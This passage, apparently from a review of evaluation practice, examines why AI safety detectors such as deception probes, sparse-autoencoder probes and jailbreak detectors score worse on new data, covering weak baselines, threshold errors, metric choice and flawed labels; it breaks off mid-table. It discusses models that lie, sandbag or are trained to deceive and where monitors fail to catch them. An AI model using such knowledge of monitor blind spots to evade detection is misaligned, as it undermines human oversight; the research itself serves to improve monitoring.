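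The unseen lies were detectable in principle. Qwen3 235B, a much larger model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on its own lies with a simple prompt and no special training.

Combining more datasets did not improve transfer, which suggests that narrow training data is not the whole problem. The detectors may have learned a separate cue for each setting instead of anything the settings had in common. The broadly trained probe from Hollinsworth and colleagues did transfer to a new setting, though only in their own test.

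*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* reports an even larger gap. Its probes were trained only on lies told under instruction. With the most data and the fullest access to the model's internals, they had an average AUROC of 0.99 on new transcripts of such lies and 0.67 on other types of lie.

The drop was larger when the new lies differed more from those in the training data. On Llama 3.3 70B, AUROC fell by 0.18 in a game where the model claims the opposite of its usual description of itself. The model can be instructed to lie in this game, much as in the training data. AUROC fell by 0.49, to chance, when the model avoided its usual answer to a question because of the harm the answer might do.

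Beyond about 560 transcripts, more training data kept improving the probes' scores on the type of lie they were trained on, but their average score on new types fell slightly. A larger sample should reduce errors due to chance, so this pattern suggests that training was fitting the probes more closely to one type of lie.

A detector could fail on new lies because the activations lack the necessary information or because training picked out the wrong part of them. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to determine which. They trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on deception in role-play and tested them on three other datasets from the Apollo team.

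| Test dataset | Probe trained on role-play | Probe trained on the test dataset's own kind of lie | Role-play probe with hand-picked directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 | 0.832 |

The table gives AUROCs for the two harder datasets. On the third, the role-play probe already reached 0.874. The middle column shows that the activations did contain the information. For the last column, Yoo and Skapars broke the role-play activations into 100 main directions of variation and looked for a small set that worked well on the new data. They still trained the probe only on role-play, but using only about 14 of those directions.

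The role-play data therefore contained a signal that transfers, but an ordinary probe mixed it with cues that work only for role-play. Finding the right directions required labelled lies from the new dataset, which someone trying to detect an unknown kind of lie would not have. When a language model instead chose the directions from written descriptions, without seeing the new data, the probe reached 0.881 on the insider-trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

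### Swapping the study designs

All of these studies changed the data but left open whether the original authors' other choices also mattered. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, tested this more directly. They took two papers that each report good results for a new method on the same task and ran each method through the other paper's tests, which they call cross-design validation. They did this in biostatistics, for methods that sort cancer patients into subtypes using molecular data and for methods that find genes whose activity differs between two groups.

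| Method | Task | Under its own paper's design | Under the rival paper's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Cancer subtypes | First of 4 methods | Fourth of 8 at best |
| NEMO | Cancer subtypes | First or joint first of 8 on two of four measures | First of 4 |
| SFMEB | Gene activity | First in 13 of 15 settings | Last in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg | Gene activity | Good, with some severe failures | Last in 10 of 15 settings |

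Three of the four methods did worse under the rival's design. Nießl and colleagues then swapped the datasets, the competing methods and the measures of success one at a time. Swapping the datasets made the most difference in both tasks.

Nießl and colleagues had not expected the choice of datasets to matter for the cancer methods, NEMO and PINSPlus, because both papers drew the same types of data from the same public archive. The ten cancers in NEMO's paper were also among the 34 in PINSPlus's. In its own paper, PINSPlus found patient groups with different survival in nine of those ten cancers. It did much worse on NEMO's versions of the same ten, which Nießl and colleagues attributed mainly to preprocessing, the cleaning and filtering done before the analysis. A dataset can therefore favour one method even when a rival's dataset covers the same diseases and comes from the same archive.

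The experiment can't show why methods did better on the datasets from their own papers. The inventors may have chosen data that suited the method, or adjusted the method until it suited the data. Both are forms of selection, but Nießl and colleagues do not assume that anyone did either deliberately. In SFMEB's case, a bug in the original code had made competing methods look better than they were. NEMO was the one method that still performed well, possibly in part because its inventors had taken their test design from an earlier benchmark study and settled on it before testing the method.

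Narrow coverage better explains MBCdeg's drop. Its inventors had reported that it sometimes failed badly when more than about half of the genes differed between the groups, and all four of its worst results in the rival's tests came from such settings. The drop came partly from a known limit that the new tests happened to trigger more often.

Nießl and colleagues also point out that they know each method less well than its inventors do. PINSPlus's inventors, for instance, might have normalised the new data before running the method on them. The study also can't show how common such drops are, since it covers only four methods, which the team picked for their public, working code.

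### A new test set that kept the ranking

Methods can keep their ranking when the data changes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 photos, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They drew the photos from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the same instructions for checking the labels. Every classifier they tested did worse on the new photos, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points.

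The models ranked almost the same on both test sets. The best model on the old one came third on the new one, and AlexNet, an early network, was 64th on both. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10, each point corresponded to about 1.7. If researchers had spent years picking models that happened to suit the old photos, the newest models should have lost most of their lead.

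Recht and colleagues suspected that the new photos were slightly harder. They had asked roughly ten workers per photo whether it showed the object in its label, and had chosen new photos to match the old ones in the share of workers who said yes. When they instead chose the photos with the highest share, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test set.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why the matching failed. Ten workers' opinions give a noisy estimate, and the new photos came from a pool that was less clear on average than ImageNet's. High agreement on a new photo was therefore more likely to be due to luck, just as the best of ten detectors is likely to have been lucky. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each photo to 40 workers, average agreement was 85% for the old test set and 81% for the new one.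 After they corrected for this, 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5 points.

This is good evidence against selection as a general cause of large drops. Researchers had been tuning classifiers on these test sets for almost a decade, so there was plenty of time for selection to distort the ranking. Selection may distort the results more for a new lie detector, whose inventors can choose both the detector and a small test set. Even so, choosing the best of ten versions adds only about 0.03 in the worked example, whereas the lie detectors lost between 0.2 and 0.3 when the type of lie changed.

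We can learn much less about shortcuts or narrow coverage from the ImageNet result, because the new photos came from the same source as the old ones. A classifier that relied on some quirk of that source would have kept its advantage. Outside tests of safety detectors are usually more like the swap between rival papers, because they use new kinds of lies or prompts. In a similar case, several detectors of image outliers lost their lead once the unfamiliar photos came from the same source as the familiar ones.

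Narrow coverage is the most broadly supported explanation for the drop in lie detectors' performance. Three teams found it with fine-tuned language models, small neural networks and linear probes, and it also fits the way older detectors failed on a model that was merely told to keep a secret. The most conclusive single result is the sandbagging study's demonstration of shortcuts. Shortcuts probably also explain much of the collapse in the performance of malicious-prompt probes trained on just two datasets.

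For lies, it is still unclear how much of the drop comes from shortcuts and how much from narrow coverage. The detectors that scored 0.95 and 0.99 on familiar types were tested on examples from the same collection as their training data, so shortcuts may have raised those scores too. To separate the causes, a second team would have to collect new lies of the familiar types. If a detector still scored 0.95 on those, narrow coverage would explain nearly all of its drop on other types. If it fell to 0.75, shortcuts would explain most of the drop.

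## How much of the reported advantage comes from weak baselines?

A new detector can look like an advance because it was compared with a baseline that was performing below its best. This can happen without bad intent, since researchers may spend months tuning their own method and then run the baseline once with its default settings.

Suppose two methods are equally good, and the true AUROC of each varies with its settings around 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A team that tries 50 settings of its own method, and has enough data to identify the best, can expect an AUROC of about 0.845. If the team runs the baseline with one ordinary setting, it can expect 0.80, so the new method appears to be about 0.045 better. This lead will hold up on fresh data, unlike a lucky score on a small test set, because the tuned method really is better than the untuned baseline. The lead will disappear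 only when someone tunes the baseline too.

A baseline can also be weak because it gets its input in a form that suits only the new method, or because it is an outdated version. Sometimes the comparison leaves out an obvious rival. Counting words was nearly enough to classify the malicious prompts on which probes had looked very accurate, and a language model that only read the transcripts beat every baseline probe in Aletheia's Quest.

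### Probes built on sparse autoencoders

The sparse-autoencoder probe is the best-documented case among safety detectors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns a model's activations into a much longer list of features, then rebuilds the activations from that list. It is trained to do this accurately with only a few features above zero. Ideally, each feature then stands for one recognisable concept.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built their SAE probes in two steps. They first scored every feature by how differently it behaves on the two kinds of training example:

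difference for feature i = |average of zᵢ over positive examples − average of zᵢ over negative examples|

Here zᵢ is the feature's value at the last token of the text. They kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences and trained a logistic regression on those alone. An ordinary probe uses all the raw activations, so it can more easily pick up accidental patterns. A probe limited to a few meaningful features might do better when data is scarce or misleading.

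In an earlier post from the same project, the two lead researchers reported that SAE probes beat the baselines 27% of the time across datasets and training sizes, and had some advantages when data was scarce. But a method with that success rate helps only if users can tell in advance when to choose it.

### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues designed a test of exactly that, which they call the quiver of arrows. The quiver is the set of methods a user already has, and the SAE probe is a new arrow. For each dataset, the user picks the method with the best AUROC on validation data, which is set aside for such choices, and then measures that method on separate test data. The researchers do this with and without SAE probes in the quiver and compare the two test scores. An invented example shows why the choice must not depend on the test data:

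| Method | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| SAE probe, 16 features | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| SAE probe, 128 features | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Without SAE probes, the user picks logistic regression and gets 0.89. Adding SAE probes leads the user to pick the larger SAE probe and get 0.88, which is slightly worse. A researcher who instead compared the best test scores with and without SAE probes would report a gain, from 0.90 to 0.91.

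The comparison used 113 datasets, each with a yes/no question such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. The five baselines all used raw activations from Gemma 2 9B: logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. With plentiful, balanced data, a user who could choose between these baselines and sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

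They then tried four harder conditions in which they expected SAE probes to do better:

| Condition | What changed | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | Quiver |
| Unbalanced classes | Positive examples made up 5% to 95% of the data | Quiver |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Test prompts altered or translated, on eight datasets | SAE probe against logistic regression |

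The last two conditions required a direct comparison because the validation data no longer represented the test data. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of the four conditions. Results on Llama 3.1 8B were similar for plentiful, scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data, except on a few datasets where SAE probes did well.

One feature failed on shifted data because it responded to the English phrase "living room" but not at all to the French one. Its AUROC fell from 0.99 on English text to 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. The feature therefore represented something narrower than the concept.

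The comparison may have slightly favored the baselines. All the probes on Gemma used activations from layer 20, which the researchers chose because the baselines did best there on average. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the two lead researchers, objected that some concepts may be easy to detect from a few features only at another layer. Raw-activation probes can still detect these concepts by combining many weak signals, but a probe limited to a few features can't. Someone replied that this was a fair point but expected it to make little difference. On the other hand, the researchers chose which SAEs to use partly from test results, which would have favored the SAE probes.

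### Pooling over tokens

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) reported a slight advantage for SAE features in detecting prompts about biological weapons. The Anthropic team asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. Kantamneni and colleagues later could not reproduce the advantage and suggested two possible reasons. The earlier study covered a single task, which might be one of the few where SAE probes have an advantage, or its baseline might have been too weak.

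The suspected weakness was in how the probes combined information from different tokens. Bricken and colleagues used max-pooling for both SAE features and raw activations, taking the highest value each one reached anywhere in the prompt. Max-pooling suits SAE features much better than raw activations, so using it for both may have made the comparison unfair.

An SAE feature is zero unless its concept is present, so its maximum across tokens shows whether the concept appeared anywhere. The maximum of a single raw activation usually doesn't show this, because models tend to represent a concept by a combination of many activations. For example, a model with only two activations, x₁ and x₂, might represent a reference to weapons by a large value of x₁ − x₂.

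| Prompt | First token (x₁, x₂) | Second token (x₁, x₂) | Raw activations after max-pooling | SAE feature after max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions weapons | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, 3) | 3 |
| Does not | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (3, 3) | 0 |

The SAE feature in this example is x₁ − x₂, or zero if that is negative. It separates the prompts perfectly. Max-pooling the raw activations combines values from different tokens, which makes the prompts identical, so no later classifier can tell them apart.

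Raw activations need a method that keeps each token's values together. Kantamneni and colleagues used attention pooling:

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ holds all the activations at token t. The probe learns weights v, which score each token, and weights q, which set how much each token's score counts. If v and q are both (1, −1), the first prompt scores about 2.99 and the second scores 0, so the raw activations already contained the information needed to tell the prompts apart.

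The researchers then counted how often SAE probes won on a random sample of their datasets:

| SAE probes | Baselines | Datasets won by SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Max-pooled or last token, chosen on validation data | Attention-pooled or last token, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

More than half of the pooled probes' wins disappeared once the baseline could also use the whole prompt. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the counts are small and the sample size is unclear. The paper gives the sample as 60 datasets, but its results table lists 46, and the rates match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. Still, SAE probes won only a small minority of datasets in every version.

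Bricken and colleagues had themselves suggested that attention pooling might improve both kinds of classifier, and had called raw activations a strong baseline. The *Takeaways* post says that the later study's lead researchers wanted SAEs to win, but were misled several times by promising SAE results that shrank or vanished when they built a better baseline.

Weak pooling doesn't explain every positive result. A 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues found that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets, but it pooled SAE features over the whole text and compared them only with single-token baselines. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that Gallifant's and Kantamneni's teams both tested pooling and still disagreed. It argues that finding the cause would require running both approaches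 with the same model, data, feature selection and classifier.

### More tests of SAE probes

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE probes could detect harmful requests hidden by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They trained the probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others, using harmful and harmless requests from new sources. An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. SAE probes with about 20 features did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new data.

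The team worked hard to improve the losing method. They suspected that the SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, but training some of them further on conversations closed only about half the gap for single-feature probes. They also trained linear probes on activations reconstructed by the original SAEs. These probes lost only 0.002 AUROC on familiar test data but 0.048 on the new data, which suggests that the SAEs had discarded information the probes needed.

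The SAEs improved the baseline by exposing a flaw in the training data. An SAE feature that responded to question marks revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The researchers removed that difference before training the probes, so the linear probe couldn't use it as a shortcut. The final comparison doesn't count this contribution, so it understates how useful the SAEs were. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws by checking which tokens an ordinary probe responded to, but it took an SAE result to prompt them to look.

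These two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. They had also helped build the main set of SAEs that both studies used, so they had no obvious reason to want SAEs to fail.

With a real language model, it is hard to know whether an SAE has missed a concept or the model never represented it in a simple way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoided this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features:

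activations = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b

Each feature has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength cᵢ, which is usually zero, and b is a constant. This is the structure SAEs are designed to recover. The researchers measured how well each SAE feature detected the true feature it most resembled. They used F1, which is high only if a detector misses few cases and raises few false alarms. The best SAE scored about 0.88, while logistic regression scored 0.974.

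SAEs can therefore fall short even when every concept has a simple representation. But some gap is unsurprising, because logistic regression learned from labelled examples of each feature and the SAEs did not. The result is more relevant to a company that already knows what it wants to detect than to a researcher exploring a model for unknown concepts.

### Later results in favor of SAEs

In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI found that SAE-based probes outperformed raw-activation probes when computing power was limited at inference time. They also considered asking the model itself, a baseline that is easy to overlook. They found this reasonable when computing power isn't limited, though probes could do much better with enough training data.

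Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports a second positive result. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that detect personal information in text handled by AI agents. Probes trained on artificial data worked much better on real data when they used SAE features. Smith and colleagues found the opposite for harmful requests, but Goodfire's result fits one from Bricken and colleagues. When Bricken and colleagues translated prompts into other languages or encodings, SAE features had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. Their SAE was trained mostly on biology text, so its features may have captured the relevant concepts better than a general SAE's would.

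SAE designs have also improved. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beat the other SAEs tested on a standard benchmark but was only marginally better on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. SAE probes may still be worth trying when the data will shift in a way that suits the SAE's training, but their advantage is not general.

### When rounding weakens the baseline

A baseline can also lose accuracy through rounding. The maximum softmax probability, the usual baseline for out-of-distribution detection, is often extremely close to 1. Suppose a classifier with two categories scores two images. For the first image, one logit leads the other by 20, which gives a probability about two billionths below 1. For the second, the lead is 30, which gives a probability about 20,000 times closer to 1. Computers usually store these probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which are too coarse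 to distinguish either from 1, so both images get the same score and the detector can't rank them.

Jaeger and colleagues discovered the problem when they stored logits in 16 bits to save disk space. They then measured how well softmax separated a classifier's mistakes from its correct answers when computed at three levels of numerical precision. The table shows their results for ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

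| Precision | Vision transformer: scores with rounding errors | Vision transformer: AUROC | Convolutional network: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 92% | 0.693 | 0.920 |
| 32 bits | 82% | 0.859 | 0.937 |
| 64 bits | 2% | 0.949 | 0.937 |

A competing method with an AUROC of 0.90 on the transformer would beat softmax at the usual precision but lose to it at 64 bits. Rounding affects the transformer more because it is more accurate and more confident, so more of its softmax scores round to 1. Scores computed directly from logits avoid this rounding, which gives them an accidental advantage. Computing softmax at 64 bits, or dividing the logits by a constant first, fixes the problem.

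Softmax was hard to beat in the study partly because the study had fixed this error. But the error had almost no effect on convolutional networks at 32 bits, so it can't explain the advantages reported in the many published comparisons that used them. The table also covers only mistakes on familiar images, and the error's effect on detecting unfamiliar ones could be larger or smaller.

### Weak baselines in other fields

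Weak baselines are a problem in other fields too. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve equations for fluids. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. A fair comparison of speed requires an efficient standard method. It also requires equal accuracy, because almost any solver can run faster if it is allowed larger errors.

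A count like this shows how common weak baselines are, but not how much of each advantage they explain, since a method that beats a weak baseline might also beat a strong one. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) came closer to measuring that. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, and recent papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. Some of the newer methods had used stronger networks than the old ones. When Musgrave and colleagues gave old and new methods the same network and automated search for settings, the improvements were marginal at best.

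Weak baselines can also hide a lack of progress across a whole field. If ten papers each beat the same old baseline by 10%, the tenth may be no better than the first. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) examined a decade of papers on document search. Dozens reported gains on shared test collections, often statistically significant, but there was little evidence that search had improved overall. The baselines were often worse than the median system from the original public evaluations of those collections.

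### A fair tuning budget

The simplest rule is to try the same number of settings for every method. Kantamneni and colleagues came close. Their five baselines had ten settings each, or 50 in total. The main quiver test added six SAE probes, which at ten settings each makes 60 more settings.

Trying the same number of configurations for each method doesn't guarantee equally good tuning, though. Logistic regression had one setting to adjust, so ten values covered it well. The boosted decision trees had eight settings, which would make 6,561 combinations with just three values each, and the researchers sampled ten. If anything, the more complicated baselines were under-tuned, so more tuning would probably have made the SAE probes look worse by comparison.

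A better rule is to keep tuning each method until further attempts stop improving its validation score. The tuning should cover every choice that can help, including the layer, the pooling method and the numerical precision, because a thorough search over one setting can't make up for a bad choice of input. Researchers who try five ways of pooling for their own method should look equally hard for one that suits the baseline. They should also tune every method on the same validation data, and never on the test data.

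Results with little tuning are still useful, because some users can't do more. A method that works well at its first setting has an advantage over one that needs 50 tries. Researchers can show this by plotting each method's best validation score against the number of settings tried. If the new method leads after one setting but not after 50, its advantage is that it is easier to tune.

Running a probe takes so much less compute than running a second language model that a small loss of accuracy may be acceptable. Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute, but many probes can share it. A user choosing a detector for live traffic would want to compare methods at the same compute per conversation, whereas an auditor with a few hundred transcripts could reasonably compare their best accuracy regardless of compute.

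## How much depends on the metric, the threshold and the statistical test?

Even with fair data and a well-tuned baseline, the choices a team makes when turning a detector's scores into a published result can distort that result.

### The Apollo probe's threshold

The Apollo probe's score for a reply is the average of its token scores. To get a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, a team should score many ordinary replies this way and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code instead pooled the token scores from all the ordinary replies and took the 99th percentile of the pool. They could reproduce the published result only by copying this apparent mistake. When they used reply averages instead, the true positive rate (TPR) on the role-playing data, in which a model plays characters with a reason to lie, fell from 96% to 73.2%.

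Pooling token scores gives long replies more weight. Suppose a team calibrates on 100 ordinary replies, of which 95 have 200 tokens each and five have only 10. Every token in the long replies scores below 0.2, while the short replies average 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The short replies supply only 0.3% of the tokens, so the 99th percentile of the pool is below 0.2. A threshold set there flags all five short replies, so the false positive rate is at least 5%. A threshold of 0.6 would flag only one reply in 100, as intended, but it would also miss a lie that averages 0.4.

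Pooling can also make the threshold too high, because the scores of single tokens vary more than reply averages. If every reply averages 0.1 but one token in fifty scores 0.9, the pooled threshold is 0.9 and the detector flags nothing. The Apollo probe's pooled threshold must have been too low, and must have flagged more than 1% of the ordinary replies, because correcting it reduced the TPR without changing any scores. Cooney and colleagues don't explain why it was too low, so the weight of long replies is only one possible reason.

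They remark that such a small difference in method might not be expected to matter much, but the probe's inventors had warned that the threshold was unstable and that even reading a different layer could greatly alter the share of lies caught. The probe's ranking of replies was not in dispute. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) cites its original AUROC on the role-playing data as 0.964. AUROC measures ranking, so changing the threshold cannot affect it.

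### Calibrating on the wrong prompts

A correctly calculated threshold can still fail if real users write differently from the people who wrote the calibration prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested this with detectors of jailbreak prompts. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated set of harmless instructions, and measured what share of harmless prompts from real chatbot users it flagged. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. It flagged between 12% and 27% of the real users' harmless prompts, depending on the language model.

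The researchers had calibrated on only 200 Dolly prompts, but they calculated that chance would rarely push the rate above about 9%. Calibrating MTK on an equally small number of real users' prompts also gave fewer false positives than calibrating on Dolly. The kind of prompt therefore mattered more than the number. For MTK on Llama 2, the results were:

| Prompts used to set the threshold | FPR on real users' prompts | Average TPR over 12 kinds of jailbreak |
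|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 23.6% | 96.5% |
| Real users' prompts | 5.4% | 57.0% |

A paper that tested only on Dolly could truthfully report that MTK catches 96.5% of jailbreaks at a nominal FPR of 5%, but a company that deployed MTK with that threshold would flag almost a quarter of its users' harmless prompts.

Sometimes a small change in the threshold greatly changes how many attacks a method detects. One kind of jailbreak adds a specially constructed suffix to a harmful request. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of these prompts at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Its AUROC for these prompts was 0.942.

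### What a ranking metric hides

AUROC averages the TPR over every FPR from 0 to 100%, so FPRs below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to it. A detector that catches nothing at FPRs below 1% and everything at higher FPRs has an AUROC of 0.99, but it is useless to someone who needs an FPR below 1%.

The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking. These are average results over the 12 kinds of jailbreak for three of the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested on Llama 3, with thresholds set on real users' prompts:

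| Detector | AUROC | TPR at a target FPR of 5% | TPR at a target FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 0.742 | 0.174 |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 0.646 | 0.200 |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 0.683 | 0.416 |

The linear probe has the lowest AUROC of the three methods but catches more than twice as many jailbreaks as MTK at the strictest setting. The researchers had to adapt GradSafe to this model, and they warn against using their results to rank the methods. The change in order between MTK and the linear probe doesn't depend on that adaptation.

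AUROC can also understate how much worse a detector performs on new data. Bajwa and Poesio trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to recognise high-stakes conversations, such as those in which someone could get hurt. On prompts like those in its training data, the probe had an AUROC of 0.996 and caught 94% of the high-stakes cases at an FPR of 1%. On real conversations from another source, its AUROC was still 0.755, but it caught only 7% of the high-stakes cases at the same FPR. One of their probes for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) had an AUROC of 0.802 on new data but caught only 2% of the sycophantic responses.

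*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests a probe moved from one language model to another. On a dataset of harmful content, the true positive rate at a 10% false positive rate fell from 82% to 55%, a larger drop than in AUROC.

There are still good reasons to report AUROC. Bajwa and Poesio point out that different types of probe produce scores on different scales, so no single threshold is comparable across them. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses AUROC as its main metric because it studies how well a model's internals separate lies from truth, and it leaves strict limits on false positives to future work. AUROC suits that question, but it is much weaker evidence that a detector is ready for use.

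### Was the collapse on trained liars a threshold problem?

The table sets the median balanced accuracies that Cooney and colleagues found beside the median AUROCs, which fell less on models trained to lie.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
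| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On trained liars, the Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes had the same median AUROC, so the Did-You-Lie probe's higher balanced accuracy seems to come mostly from where its threshold happened to fall.

A rough calculation shows how much a better threshold could have helped the Apollo probe. Suppose the scores of lies and honest replies follow two normal curves of equal width, whose centres are d standard deviations apart. Then:

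AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

best possible balanced accuracy = Φ(d/2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.75 gives d = 0.95 and a best balanced accuracy of 0.68, so moving the threshold could recover about half of the fall from 0.85 to 0.52. The other half reflects a poorer ranking, which moving the threshold does not change.

The threshold with better balanced accuracy would flag about a third of honest replies, far more than the 1% that Cooney and colleagues aimed for. In the same calculation, a false positive rate of exactly 1% gives a true positive rate of 8.5% and a balanced accuracy of 0.54, close to the reported 0.52. So their threshold was a poor choice for balanced accuracy, but a user who needs few false positives would have gained little by changing it.

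AUROC also gives a slightly different result for the test in which an ordinary model was only told to keep the user's gender secret. The Apollo probe scored 0.68 and the unrelated-questions classifier 0.65 to 0.70, compared with at least 0.90 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The two older detectors therefore had some signal, but they ranked this kind of lie much less accurately than trivia lies, so a bad threshold doesn't fully explain their failure.

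### A contest that changed its metric

Aletheia's Quest ranked entries by balanced accuracy for three weeks and then switched to AUROC. According to EleutherAI, the organisers' simple language-model judge had an average AUROC of 0.961 on the Iris validation set, but a balanced accuracy of 0.821.

The gap was wider for some probes. On the Qwen models in Iris, the Did-You-Lie probe had an AUROC of 0.854 but a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.500, which is chance. Its near-chance average in the contest therefore doesn't show that its ranking was useful on Qwen and inverted on Gemma, where its AUROC was 0.338.

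Switching metrics changed the baselines' scores much more than their order. Averaged over both validation sets, the judge came first and the model judging itself came last on both metrics. The mean probe and the follow-up probe swapped second and third place.

### One lie in a thousand

Neither AUROC nor balanced accuracy depends on how common lies are, but the usefulness of a flag does. If p is the share of replies that are lies, then:

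share of flags that are right = (TPR × p) / [TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)]

Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a lie. Then 100,000 replies contain 100 lies and 99,900 honest replies, and an FPR of 1% produces 999 false alarms. The first two rows of the table use the Apollo probe's TPR before and after the correction, and the other two vary the FPR.

| TPR | FPR | Lies caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Balanced accuracy |
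|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 1% | 96 | 999 | 9% | 0.975 |
| 73.2% | 1% | 73 | 999 | 7% | 0.861 |
| 73.2% | 0.1% | 73 | 100 | 42% | 0.866 |
| 96% | 5% | 96 | 4,995 | 2% | 0.955 |

The correction hardly changes how much a user can trust a flag, because nearly all flags are false alarms with or without it. It has a much larger effect on the number of missed lies, which rises from 4 to 27 in every 100. Cutting the FPR to a tenth makes flags far more reliable than the extra TPR did. Balanced accuracy is misleading here because it ranks the detector in the last row, whose flags are right 2% of the time, well above the one whose flags are right 42% of the time.

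Whether 9% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag only sends the reply to a slower, more accurate check, the first detector cuts the number of replies that need that check from 100,000 to about 1,100, and these include 96 of the 100 lies. If each flag blocks a reply, the detector blocks ten honest replies for every lie.

A low FPR is also hard to measure. Bajwa and Poesio do not report TPR at a 1% FPR for datasets with fewer than 100 honest examples. One of their datasets has only 27, so a single false alarm means an FPR of 3.7%. Even with 500 honest replies, a detector whose true FPR is 1% will usually raise between 1 and 10 false alarms, which gives a measured FPR of 0.2% to 2%. Depending on the measured rate, a user could expect between 5% and 32% of the first detector's flags to be right, when the true figure is 9%.

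### Labels that reward long answers

Every metric discussed so far depends on correct labels. Some researchers produce the labels with another metric, and its errors can make a detector look better than it is. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) documents this for hallucination detectors, which are meant to flag answers that a language model has made up.

To label answers as right or wrong, many papers on these detectors use ROUGE, a score originally designed for summaries. The version in this study finds the longest sequence of words that the answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. It then combines the share of the answer's words that match (P) with the share of the reference's words that match (R):

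ROUGE score = 2PR / (P + R)

Answers with a ROUGE score below 0.3 count as hallucinations. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and a model's answer is "The capital of France is the city of Paris". One of the answer's nine words matches, so precision is 1/9, recall is 1 and the score is 0.2. ROUGE labels this correct answer as a hallucination because it is long. If the reference is "3 May 1921" and the answer is "3 May 1922", the score is 0.67 and the wrong answer counts as correct.

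The researchers relabelled answers from two language models by asking GPT-4o mini to judge their factual accuracy. The table gives AUROCs for four detectors on Mistral 7B's answers to questions from Google searches. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, and semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across ten answers to the same question. Eigenscore and eRank use the model's internals.

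| Detector | Labels from ROUGE | Labels from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
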